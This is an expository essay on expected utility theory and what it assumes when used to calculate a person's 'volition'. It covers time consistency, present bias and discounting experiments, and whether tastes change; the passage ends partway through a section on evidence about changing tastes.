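# Human preferences and the assumptions of expected utility: time invariance, separability and perfect knowledge

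## Expected utility and the simple calculation of what a person wants

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. It represents a person with a probability function, which records how likely she thinks each possible outcome is, and a utility function, which records how much she wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, she should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in 1926, but the versions now in use go back to work published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and by Leonard Savage in 1954.

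Expected utility theory represents wants and beliefs separately, which suggests a way to work out what a misinformed person really wants. The calculation keeps her utility function, replaces her probabilities with the true ones, and picks the option that then has the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2003) defended a calculation of this kind in *Constructing volition*, a message to an internet mailing list, and called its result "volition". The calculation assumes that the utility function stays the same over time, that its parts have values of their own, and that it can be distinguished from beliefs. Finding the function by asking the person also requires that she know what it is. Expected utility theory itself needs only some of these assumptions.

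### Outcomes, gambles and utility

An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the person cares about. A gamble, or lottery, assigns probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. A sure thing counts as a gamble with a single outcome.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson explain utility with an example of three holidays. Suppose a person prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Bangkok. Any numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent her ranking, so 0, 1 and 2 work as well as 0, 1 and 100. But these numbers don't measure how much more she likes one holiday than another, so their averages are meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, which is higher than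 the 2.5 for an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5.

We can get the missing information from her attitude to gambles. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at three quarters, then on a scale where Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If she were instead indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was one in ten, Bangkok would have a utility of 0.1, only slightly higher than Amsterdam's.

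### The four axioms and the theorem

This way of measuring assumes that she values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued for this assumption from four conditions on her preferences, which they stated without reference to utility. A ≼ B means that she likes B at least as much as A, A ~ B means that she is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)C} is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or gambles.

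- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both). She can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then there is a probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the worst and the best of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any C, and any p greater than 0 and no greater than 1, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. A preference between two gambles is unchanged when she mixes both in the same proportion with a third.

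All four have critics. Against completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. She may have no view, and many philosophers think that rationality does not oblige her to form one. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a dollar to get A back, which leaves her where she began and a dollar poorer. (The pump needs several trades, so it also supposes that her preferences hold still while she makes them.)

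Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of death for ten dollars. This can seem wrong to someone who thinks she would refuse at any odds, but she accepts such a chance when she crosses a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, since a car could kill her.

The risk of a cancelled trip illustrates the case for the independence axiom. Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and a strike is equally likely to cancel either trip. She should still book Bangkok, because if there is a strike she stays at home whichever trip she booked, and if there isn't she gets the trip she prefers. This reasoning is attractive, but many people violate the axiom in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

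Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble L whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x),

EU(L) = Σ u(x) p(x).

The holiday example shows how the proof works. Continuity guarantees that for every outcome she ranks between Amsterdam and Cardiff, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that she finds equally good. That chance is the outcome's utility. If she has an even gamble between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets her replace Bangkok with the gamble she finds equally good, a three-quarter chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. She then has a gamble within a gamble, with an overall chance of Cardiff of ½ × ¾, or 0.375. (The proof assumes that she cares only about overall probabilities,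 not how many draws produce them.) The same procedure reduces every gamble to a single chance of Cardiff, equal to the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Independence also implies that she prefers the larger chance. She therefore prefers the even gamble between Bangkok and Amsterdam to a 30% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, because 0.375 is more than 0.3.

These utilities summarize her preferences. Her preferences determine the values of 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, so the numbers are not the reason she prefers Bangkok. Yudkowsky (2004) made the same point in *Re: Collective Volition*, another message to the same list, writing that in the original mathematics "wanting is deduced from deciding, not the other way around".

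The preferences do not fix the zero or the unit of the scale either. If Amsterdam is given 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way between them, and the order of the gambles stays the same. For any positive a and any b, au + b represents the same preferences as u, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius measure the same temperatures. Utility in this sense therefore has no absolute level and does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may agree on every choice among the holidays and on every gamble over them, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

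### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory deals with gambles whose probabilities are given, as in a casino. People seldom have such probabilities in everyday life. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have years of weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to this mountain on this day. Savage's theory deals with choices like hers. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that the earlier theorem assumes objective probabilities and derives utility, while Savage found axioms that yield subjective probability and utility together.

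He began with states of the world, which the person cannot control and is uncertain about, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, assigns a very comfortable stroll to "no rain" and a miserable wet one to "rain". The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s and P(s) is the probability that she herself gives to s. If her preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, some pair of functions P and u represents them in this way. P is unique, and u is unique up to zero point and unit, as before.

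We can infer a person's beliefs from her preferences between bets. If she can win the same prize by betting that a coin will land heads or that it will land tails, and she prefers to bet on heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely.

The inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. Savage therefore needed an axiom that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this axiom State Neutrality, and it amounts to state-independent utility. Suppose the prize is a glass of lemonade on Saturday, and she would rather have it if Saturday is hot than if it is cold. She may think heat more likely, or she may like lemonade better in the heat, and we cannot tell which from her choice.

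One remedy is to describe the outcome more fully, as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible combinations such as "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

Most of Savage's other axioms have familiar counterparts. The first combines completeness and transitivity. Under the second, the sure-thing principle, she must ignore any states in which two acts have the same outcome when she chooses between them. This principle plays the same role as independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Another axiom requires that the event she would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. The last two axioms are technical and require that she not be indifferent between everything and that there be events of arbitrarily small probability.

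A person's preferences could satisfy every axiom on the list and still be quite disconnected from her actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants this, but adds that the best explanation of such well-ordered preferences would be that P and u do describe what drives them. A calculation that corrects her beliefs and keeps her values depends on that explanation being right.

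### Decision and volition

The proposal that Yudkowsky defended in his message of 16 September 2003 dates from five days earlier. Let U(x) be the utility of outcome x, P(x|a) the probability the person gives to x if she takes action a, and F(x|a) the objective frequency of x given a. He wrote the two products without a summation sign; in full, the scores for an action a are

decision: Σ U(x) P(x|a)

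volition: Σ U(x) F(x|a).

The person takes the action that scores highest on the first line, while her volition is the action that scores highest on the second. Both lines use the same function U, and only the probabilities differ. Yudkowsky offered this "to a first approximation". Wei Dai objected that many different pairs of utility and probability functions produce exactly the same choices. Replying in the later message, Yudkowsky conceded that humans are too inconsistent to have a U(x) in the strict sense.

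The example that goes with the formula comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay that proposes extending volition from one person to humankind. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B.

The essay gives no probabilities, so this example assumes that Fred sees a 0.7 chance that the diamond is in box A, and that getting the diamond has a utility of 1 and getting an empty box has a utility of 0. By Fred's estimate, the expected utility of box A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and that of box B is 0.3, so he asks for A. Calculating his volition means replacing his guesses with the true frequencies. The diamond is always in box B, so A scores 0 and B scores 1. Fred therefore decides on A but, in Yudkowsky's sense, wants B. Changing the utility scale doesn't change either result. If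 the diamond has a utility of 50 and the empty box 10, A and B score 38 and 22 for the decision, and 10 and 50 for the volition.

Fred's case is unusually easy because the facts remove all uncertainty, so the calculation needs only his ranking of diamond over no diamond. When some chance remains, the sizes of the utilities matter too. For example, a patient might believe an operation has even odds of success when its true success rate is 0.9. If her utilities are 1 for a cure, 0 for death on the table and 0.6 for her present condition, she declines, because she puts the operation's expected utility at 0.5, which is less than 0.6. But her volition is to have the operation, because its expected utility at the true success rate is 0.9. If her present condition were worth 0.95 to her, her volition would also be to decline. Anyone making the calculation for her therefore has to know how much she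 values her present condition.

The definition of volition is also imprecise when some chance remains. Yudkowsky described volition as the decision a person would make with perfect information, which agrees with the formula in Fred's case but may not in others. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.3 refuses to buy it. At the true frequency of 0.5, the ticket is worth 50 cents, so by the formula her volition is to buy it. But perfect information would include how the coin will land, and if it will land tails, she would not want the ticket. The simple calculation follows the formula, so it corrects her probability for heads but does not take into account how the coin will actually land.

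The 2004 essay gives four explanations of why handing Fred box A would not help him. He would be disappointed on opening it. He would later wish he had picked the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he thought that was the one. And he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. All four explanations point to the same box for Fred, but they depend on different things: how an outcome feels when it comes, what a later self thinks of an earlier choice, how a person describes her goal, and what she would choose if she knew more. The axioms don't guarantee that these agree.

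### What the theorems require and what they leave out

The relation ≼ in both theorems describes one person's preferences at one time. Suppose that on Monday a woman prefers going to the opera on Friday to going to the pub on Friday, but on Thursday she prefers the pub, having learned nothing new in between. She has no fixed utility function, meaning no single ranking of dated outcomes that holds whatever day she is asked. Her preferences on each day can still satisfy every axiom and have their own utility function. This is a problem only for the volition calculation, which requires us to keep her utility function when she has two.

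The theorems do not require an outcome's utility to be the sum of separate values for each day or each possession. This is easy to miss because expected utility is itself a sum, but that sum runs over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. All four axioms allow, for example, that a pair of shoes may be worth a great deal to a person while either shoe alone is worth nothing. Economists often do add up utilities across times or goods, but this is a further step. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it for repeated games, where one assumes that the player receives some utility at each stage and that the total is the sum. Without an assumption like this, the outcomes in the calculation have to be whole lives, which nobody can ask a person to rank.

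The theorems start from a person's preferences and do not require self-knowledge. She can have orderly preferences without being able to report the utility function that fits them or predict what she will like.

| Assumption | Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Savage | What the simple calculation uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | Axioms | Axiom | There is a ranking to work from |
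| Continuity | Axiom | A similar axiom, on events of small probability | Utilities are ordinary numbers |
| Independence | Axiom | Axiom, as the sure-thing principle | Utility can be averaged over possible outcomes |
| State-independent utility | Does not arise, since gambles come with probabilities and no states | Axiom | Beliefs can be told apart from values |
| Utility function fixed over time | Not required | Not required | There is one function to keep, whenever one asks |
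| Additivity over times or goods | Not required | Not required | The function can be pieced together from small comparisons |
| Accurate self-knowledge | Not required | Not required | The person's own reports reveal the function |

Experiments on the upper rows test the theory itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, Savage's axioms are jointly sufficient for expected utility to describe a person's choices, and many are also individually necessary, which is why much of the empirical work tests them one at a time. Someone who violates a necessary axiom has no utility function of the required kind, so the volition calculation has nothing to hold constant. Many theorists reply that the axioms set a standard of rationality, and that people who fall short of it do not refute it. Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objected that Savage's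 case for the standard relies heavily on assumptions that experiments had already refuted.

A person can violate all the assumptions in the last three rows and still be rational by the standards of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. But the calculation of what she wants fails, because it requires a stable utility function that someone can discover.

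## Time invariance, stationarity and time consistency

On Monday the woman would rather spend Friday evening at the opera, but by Thursday she would rather spend it at the pub, so she has no single utility function for the volition calculation to keep. Economists have studied changes of mind like hers mostly with sums of money, because they can vary the amount and the date of a payment independently. Time invariance, stationarity and time consistency sound alike, but they are different properties, and the calculation requires only one of them.

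### Three properties of dated preferences

In *Time Consistency*, Yoram Halevy (2015) writes (ξ, t) for a payment of ξ dollars at time t. A person has a separate set of preferences for each day, and ∼ₜ means she is indifferent on day t. In the definitions, ξ and ψ are any two sums, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are any two delays, and t′ is any other day.

- Stationarity: (ξ, t+Δ₁) ∼ₜ (ψ, t+Δ₂) if and only if (ξ, t′+Δ₁) ∼ₜ (ψ, t′+Δ₂). On a given day, her ranking of two payments does not change when both move by the same amount of time.
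- Time invariance: (ξ, t+Δ₁) ∼ₜ (ψ, t+Δ₂) if and only if (ξ, t′+Δ₁) ∼ₜ′ (ψ, t′+Δ₂). Her ranking depends only on how far off the payments are on the day we ask her, and not on the calendar date.
- Time consistency: (ξ, t+Δ₁) ∼ₜ (ψ, t+Δ₂) if and only if (ξ, t+Δ₁) ∼ₜ′ (ψ, t+Δ₂). Her ranking of two payments with fixed dates is the same whatever day we ask her.

We can relate the three properties by comparing three sums of money. Let x₁ be the sum in a week's time that she finds exactly as good as $100 today. Let x₂ be the sum in week 5 that she finds, today, exactly as good as $100 in week 4, and let x₂.₁ be the sum she gives when we ask her again in week 4. If she is stationary, x₁ = x₂. If she is time invariant, x₁ = x₂.₁, and if she is time consistent, x₂ = x₂.₁. Any two of these equations imply the third.

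Halevy proves the same for all sums and dates. Suppose first that she is stationary and time invariant, and that (ξ, t+Δ₁) ∼ₜ (ψ, t+Δ₂). By time invariance, (ξ, t′+Δ₁) ∼ₜ′ (ψ, t′+Δ₂). Her preferences on day t′ are stationary too, so we can move both payments back to their original dates and get (ξ, t+Δ₁) ∼ₜ′ (ψ, t+Δ₂), which is what time consistency requires. If she is instead stationary and time consistent, we first change the day of asking, by consistency, and then move both payments, by stationarity, to reach time invariance. And if she is time consistent and time invariant, we move the payments and the day of asking together, by invariance, and then return to the original day, by consistency. That leaves only the payments moved, as in stationarity. Every step is an "if and only if", so each argument also runs backwards. (The proof deals with payments one at a time, and an example of Schwarz's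 about wine shows that it tacitly assumes separability across dates.)

### The property that the calculation needs

The volition calculation needs time consistency, meaning one ranking of dated outcomes that holds whatever day we ask. This can be mistaken for time invariance, because in ordinary English a "time-invariant utility function" is one that doesn't change. But a person can be time invariant in Halevy's sense and still lack such a ranking.

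For example, suppose a woman has present bias, meaning she puts extra weight on whatever is immediate. She gives immediate dollars a weight of 1 and all later dollars a weight of 0.7, however much later they come.

| When she chooses | Options | Values to her | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 today or $110 in a week | 100 and 77 | $100 |
| Today | $100 in week 4 or $110 in week 5 | 70 and 77 | $110 |
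| Week 4 | $100 in week 4 or $110 in week 5 | 100 and 77 | $100 |

She is time invariant, since in week 4 she applies the same weights as today and again takes the money at hand. But today's utility function implies that she prefers $110 in week 5 to $100 in week 4, and the utility function she has in week 4 implies the reverse. She isn't mistaken about the payments, since she knows their sizes and dates, and replacing her probabilities with the true ones wouldn't remove the reversal because every payment is certain.

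Conversely, a fixed utility function doesn't require time invariance or stationarity. Suppose a tenant must pay her rent in week 4 and knows she will be short of money. Today, with money in the bank, she would rather have $110 next week than $100 now. But both today and in week 4, she prefers $100 in week 4 to $110 in week 5. Her preferences depend on the calendar, so they are neither stationary nor time invariant. The calculation can still use her ranking of these dated payments, because it never changes.

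### Models of discounting

The standard model of choices over time, exponential discounting, goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1937. It multiplies the utility of an outcome by a factor δ, usually a little below 1, for every period of delay, so an outcome t periods away has a weight of δᵗ. With a weekly δ of 0.95, and with utility equal to dollars, $110 in a week is worth $104.50 today, which is more than $100 now. If both payments are delayed by four more weeks, they are worth $85.12 and $81.45. Both values have shrunk in the same proportion, so the later payment is still worth more. A person with a δ of 0.9 would prefer the sooner payment in both cases. As Cheung (2024) explains, an exponential discounter may be patient or impatient, but the passing of time alone doesn't change her preferences. If δ stays constant, she satisfies all three of Halevy's properties.

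Under hyperbolic discounting, an extra week of delay matters less the further away the payment is. For example, a payment d weeks away might have a weight of 1/(1 + d/8). Someone with these weights prefers $110 to $100 a week earlier if the $100 is more than two weeks away. She is indifferent if the $100 is exactly two weeks away, and prefers it if it is closer.

The most widely used model of present bias puts the whole change between now and later. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to study saving across generations, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in 1997. As Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, set it out, the value of consuming x₀ now and x₁ to x_T later is

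U = u(x₀) + β Σ δᵗ u(xₜ),

where the sum runs over the future periods t = 1 to T. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A β below 1 means present bias, and a β of exactly 1 gives Samuelson's model back. The woman in the table has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1.

Robert Strotz asked in 1955 whether someone who is free to reconsider a plan will carry it out. People who don't discount exponentially often won't. Later economists call them sophisticated if they foresee this and naive if they don't. If the woman in the table is naive, she plans today to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100 in week 4. If she is sophisticated, she knows today that she will take the $100 in week 4, which is worth 70 to her now. Any sum above $100 in week 5 is worth more than 70 to her now, so she would give up almost $10 of the $110 to lock in the later payment. A time-consistent person who expected to learn nothing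 new would pay nothing to lock it in.

The naive woman falsely believes that she will wait, and the volition calculation can correct this belief. But that only makes her sophisticated, and she still ranks the two payments one way today and the other way in week 4.

Most people seem to be partly aware of their own time inconsistency. Studies that estimate both the inconsistency and people's awareness of it typically find this, according to *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021). In an online experiment reported by Cerrone (2026), participants predicted that they would choose 10% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and then chose 14% fewer.

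### Halevy's experiment

In many experiments on present bias, participants answer all the questions on one day. Researchers compare x₁ with x₂, which tests stationarity, and infer time inconsistency from the result. Halevy's proposition implies that this inference is sound only for people whose preferences are time invariant, so he measured all three properties in the same people.

His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend a tutorial every week, so collecting a delayed payment required no extra trip. On each line of one list, a student chose between $100 now and another sum in a week, which rose from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps. The line on which she switched to the later payment gave x₁. A second list, which gave x₂, offered $100 in four weeks or the same range of sums in five. Four weeks later she chose again between $100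 now and the various sums in a week, without seeing her old answers, which gave x₂.₁. Other lists used $10 instead of $100. Only about four students in each class of thirty received payments from the $100 lists, but the results for $10 were similar.

A coin toss decided whether the early or the late answers to the repeated question would count. This gave students a reason to answer carefully both times, but a student unsure of her preference could hedge by giving the same answer twice. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment, with a five-week gap, in which only the later answers counted and students did not know beforehand that they would face the question again. He analysed 117 students from the first experiment and 59 from the second.

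| Properties satisfied on the $100 lists | First experiment (117) | Second experiment (59) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the first experiment 48% of the students were time consistent, and in the second 42% were. Stationary choices were somewhat more common (56% and 58%), and time-invariant choices were about as common as consistent ones (45% and 47%). Halevy says that at least half of the subjects are time consistent, but this is true only if we allow for some imprecision in their answers. Someone who switches at $104 one month and at $105 the next may have been close to indifferent. If we ignore differences of a single line, the time-consistent shares rise to 60% and 56%.

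A one-day experiment would have misclassified many of these students. In the first experiment, 25 of the 66 students with stationary choices were time inconsistent, and 15 of the 51 with non-stationary choices were time consistent. Only 3 of the 117 students in the first experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second fitted the pattern in the present-bias table, where a person is time invariant but favours whatever is immediate. Among the time-inconsistent students, 61% in the first experiment and 65% in the second became more impatient as the payments approached. With so few students, neither share differs significantly from half.

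Halevy suggests two explanations for preferences that vary with the date. One is that a promised payment carries some risk. A student who doesn't quite trust the experimenter may insist on $100 now, yet be willing to wait from week 4 to week 5, because an experimenter who is still paying in week 4 will probably pay in week 5 too. Her choices aren't stationary, but she has no reason to revise them later. The results of an earlier version of the experiment, which Halevy describes in the *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (2015), are consistent with this. Four of the 28 students in the first wave made choices of this kind, but none of the 30 in the second wave did, and Halevy conjectured that trust had grown in the meantime.

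The other explanation is a need for cash. In the first experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, even when they could have had $110 a week later. Only 4 of them were time invariant, which makes sense if they were short of money on one of the two dates. Without these 25 students, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48% to 55%. Cash needs explain some of the inconsistency, but 41 of the remaining 92 students were still inconsistent.

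### Cash needs in a field experiment

Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, examined cash needs more directly, in Nigerian farming households whose finances they had been recording every week. Each of 240 participants divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one, and a participant could earn at most about three days' pay. Participants first made one division between tomorrow and a month from now, and another between two and three months from now. Two months later the interviewers returned unannounced, showed them their choice for the second pair of dates, and let them change it.

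Present bias with unchanging weights would lead people to violate both time consistency and stationarity. Of the participants, 43.4% violated time consistency, but only 24.2% violated both. Even among those who violated both, nearly half reversed once towards the earlier date and once towards the later. Participants who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit than the others and had lost more wealth between the two visits.

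This is what we would expect from people who cannot borrow. A household that unexpectedly becomes poorer needs the earlier money more than it expected, so it changes its plan even if β is 1. If the household foresees the shortage, it allows for it in the original plan, and its choices are non-stationary but time-consistent. The study can't rule out a special weight on the present moment, though, because its earliest payments arrived the next day.

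### Money and effort

Discounting models describe when people enjoy or suffer something, but a person can receive money one day and spend it on another. Someone with savings can take the $110 next week and still buy dinner tonight, so her choice may show little about how she values tonight. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015, *Working over Time*) therefore had participants allocate tedious work between dates, and ran a companion study with money. They found very little time inconsistency over money and considerably more present bias over effort. Participants who showed present bias in allocating the work were also more likely to want a binding commitment.

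Halevy doubts that the reward explains the difference. Citing an earlier version of the study, he points out that participants made their first decisions about effort in the laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the date. He also objects to the use of a random draw to determine which decision counted, because choices over time are sensitive to risk. More recent evidence suggests that such draws may hide present bias rather than create it. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain.

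Two meta-analyses find the same difference between money and effort. Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates, as the Nigerian farmers did. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies, without restricting the method they used.

| Reward | β in Imai and colleagues | β in Cheung and colleagues |
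|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.938 (95% interval 0.905 to 0.972) |
| Effort | 0.88 to 0.91 | Between money and other non-monetary rewards |
| All non-monetary rewards | Not estimated separately from effort | 0.750 (95% interval 0.643 to 0.857) |

Cheung and colleagues' estimate for money already corrects for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers to report the results they expected. They found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards. Imai and colleagues did find selective reporting, and after correcting for it they estimated β to be close to 1 for money and 0.90 to 0.93 for effort. The effort figure is uncertain because it is based on 24 estimates from nine studies, and one of their correction methods raises it to 0.99.

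These numbers make the woman's β of 0.7 unusual for money. At a β of 0.938, ignoring any other discounting, $110 next week is worth about $103 now. Someone with that β would wait for it both today and in week 4, so they would never reverse. But at 0.75, the estimate for non-monetary rewards, a later reward must be a third larger to match an immediate one. This makes meals and chores a bigger problem for the volition calculation than payments. An average β also hides differences between people, and Halevy's students show that quite modest averages are compatible with many people changing their minds, in both directions.

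### Reversals without inconsistency

Everyone in these experiments had weeks to learn something new. Strack and Taubinsky ask when a change of plan can show that a person was inconsistent rather than that they learned something between the two choices. One of their examples is an experiment that Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published in 1998. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack for the following week, but when they were unexpectedly allowed to change their choice a week later, only about a fifth took the healthy one.

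Suppose someone prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on 80% of days. On the other 20%, she has overeaten and prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. She cannot tell in advance which kind of day it will be, so she orders the healthy snack, whose expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. On the day, she switches to the unhealthy one 80% of the time. Her utility function has not changed, even though she looks weak-willed. Strack and Taubinsky show that a population of such people can reproduce the experiment's results. If everyone has these tastes but only 65% can foresee their state, 48% order the healthy snack in advance and 20% eat it.

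Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem covers choices along a single scale, such as what share of a budget to spend now, by people who like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. If we know a person's complete ranking of the options at the first choice, her later choices rule out time-consistent expected utility only if she reverses her ranking of the same two options every time, whatever she has learned. Someone who planned an even split, for example, would have to revise it towards the present on every occasion. Strack and Taubinsky report that such patterns are rare in actual data.

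Estimates of β are open to the same doubt, because we can't tell from choices alone when people learn their tastes, and the estimate depends on it. Suppose a person plans to divide her consumption evenly between two periods. When the first period arrives, she is equally likely to consume 5/7 or 1/3 of the total, which averages slightly more than half. Strack and Taubinsky assume logarithmic utility multiplied by a taste for consumption in each period, with both tastes averaging 1. If she learns her taste for each period only when that period begins, her choices imply a β of 2/3, which is strong present bias. If she learns it one period ahead, the same choices imply a β of 1.2, which is a bias towards the future. If what she learns in the first period raises one taste and lowers the other, β can be exactly 1.

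If reversals do come from new information of this kind, the volition calculation can keep a fixed utility function, as long as outcomes include what the person learned about, such as her appetite or her bank balance. Utility then depends on the state of the world, which Savage's axioms exclude. The ambiguity about perfect information also returns. If it means knowing the true frequencies, the person in the snack example wants the healthy snack ordered in advance. If it means knowing what each day will be like, we would order the unhealthy one on four days out of five. A lasting change of taste would be harder to handle this way than a passing appetite.

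Some reversals come from false beliefs. A student may put off an essay because she underestimates how long it will take. Strack and Taubinsky count this as a violation of time-consistent expected utility, because their definition requires correct expectations. This is the easy case for the volition calculation, which is meant to correct false beliefs.

Other evidence can distinguish inconsistency from new information better than changed plans can. If stable differences in present bias caused the revisions, the same people would revise in the same direction each time. In the recent data that Strack and Taubinsky examine, such differences explain only a small part of the variation, which suggests that passing circumstances matter a great deal. A second test is whether people will restrict their own future choices, which a time-consistent person who may learn something useful has no reason to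 do. Strack and Taubinsky accept that taking up a commitment contract rules out time-consistent expected utility, although it doesn't measure β. Halevy cites one study in which 35% of workers chose a pay scheme that committed them to their plans, and another in which 11% of smokers opened a savings account that committed them to quitting.

Even a wish for commitment doesn't prove that someone's ranking changes from day to day. Strack and Taubinsky note that people who find it unpleasant to resist temptation would also violate their conditions. On Monday, on Thursday and at the moment she is tempted, such a person may want the biscuits out of the house so that she doesn't have to resist them. Her ranking is then fixed, as long as the outcomes include the effort of resisting.

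## Tastes that change and the choice between earlier and later selves

Present bias concerns when rewards come, but people also change their minds about what is worth having. A woman who loved opera at thirty may find it dull at fifty, however near or far off the performance is. Her ranking has changed, though she is neither impatient nor mistaken about what an evening at the opera is like. The volition calculation therefore again requires a choice between two utility functions.

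### Stable tastes and changing circumstances

Some economists would deny that her tastes have changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. In their view, when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly to include the time and skill it takes to enjoy something.

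In their theory, people want the things they produce with goods, time and skill, not the goods themselves. For a music lover, utility is U(M, Z), where M is her appreciation of music and Z is everything else she enjoys. Appreciation depends on the time t she spends listening and on her musical skill S, so M = M(t, S), and S grows with past listening. An hour at a concert therefore gives an experienced listener more appreciation than it gives a beginner. She listens more as she gets older because she needs less time to produce the same appreciation, while the function U doesn't change.

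For example, suppose a year of weekly concerts gives a beginner 1 unit of utility, and gives her 3 units once she has five years' experience. A year of weekly walks always gives her 2. If she looks only a year ahead, she walks as a beginner and goes to concerts later, which looks like a change of taste. But over twenty years, concerts give her 5 × 1 + 15 × 3 = 50 units and walks give her 40. A single function ranks the two plans, and she can accept its verdict at any age. If all changes of taste were like this, the volition calculation would have one function to keep. (It would be a function in which the value of this year's concerts depends on earlier ones, so we couldn't value each year separately.)

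Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction in the same way, except that past use makes the desired experience more expensive. The user wants euphoria, and the more of it she has had, the more heroin she needs to produce it. If her demand for euphoria doesn't respond much to its cost, she uses more heroin over time but gets less euphoria. They argue that followers of fashion likewise have a constant desire, for social distinction, and need new clothes to get it because other people are competing for it too.

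Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They want economists to judge it by whether it explains more than the assumption of changing tastes does. This is a lenient test, because we can reconcile any change in behaviour with stable tastes by supposing that some unobserved skill has changed. Their specific explanations are easier to test. For example, if addicts cut their heroin use sharply when its price rose, that would count against the explanation of addiction, which requires demand to be insensitive to price. It would be evidence against the general thesis if people chose differently when their prices, incomes and relevant experience were all the same as before.

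They also hold that someone with stable tastes would not discount the future, and they knew of no significant behaviour that discounting helped to explain. The later experiments on present bias over chores and meals count against this view.

### Evidence that tastes and values change

Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) designed an experiment around Stigler and Becker's thesis. They used a randomized intervention to change people's opportunities, and tracked the same people's attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence over time. They found considerable differences between people at a single point in time, which fits poorly with the idea that everyone has the same tastes. Stigler and Becker would presumably try to explain these differences by people's circumstances.

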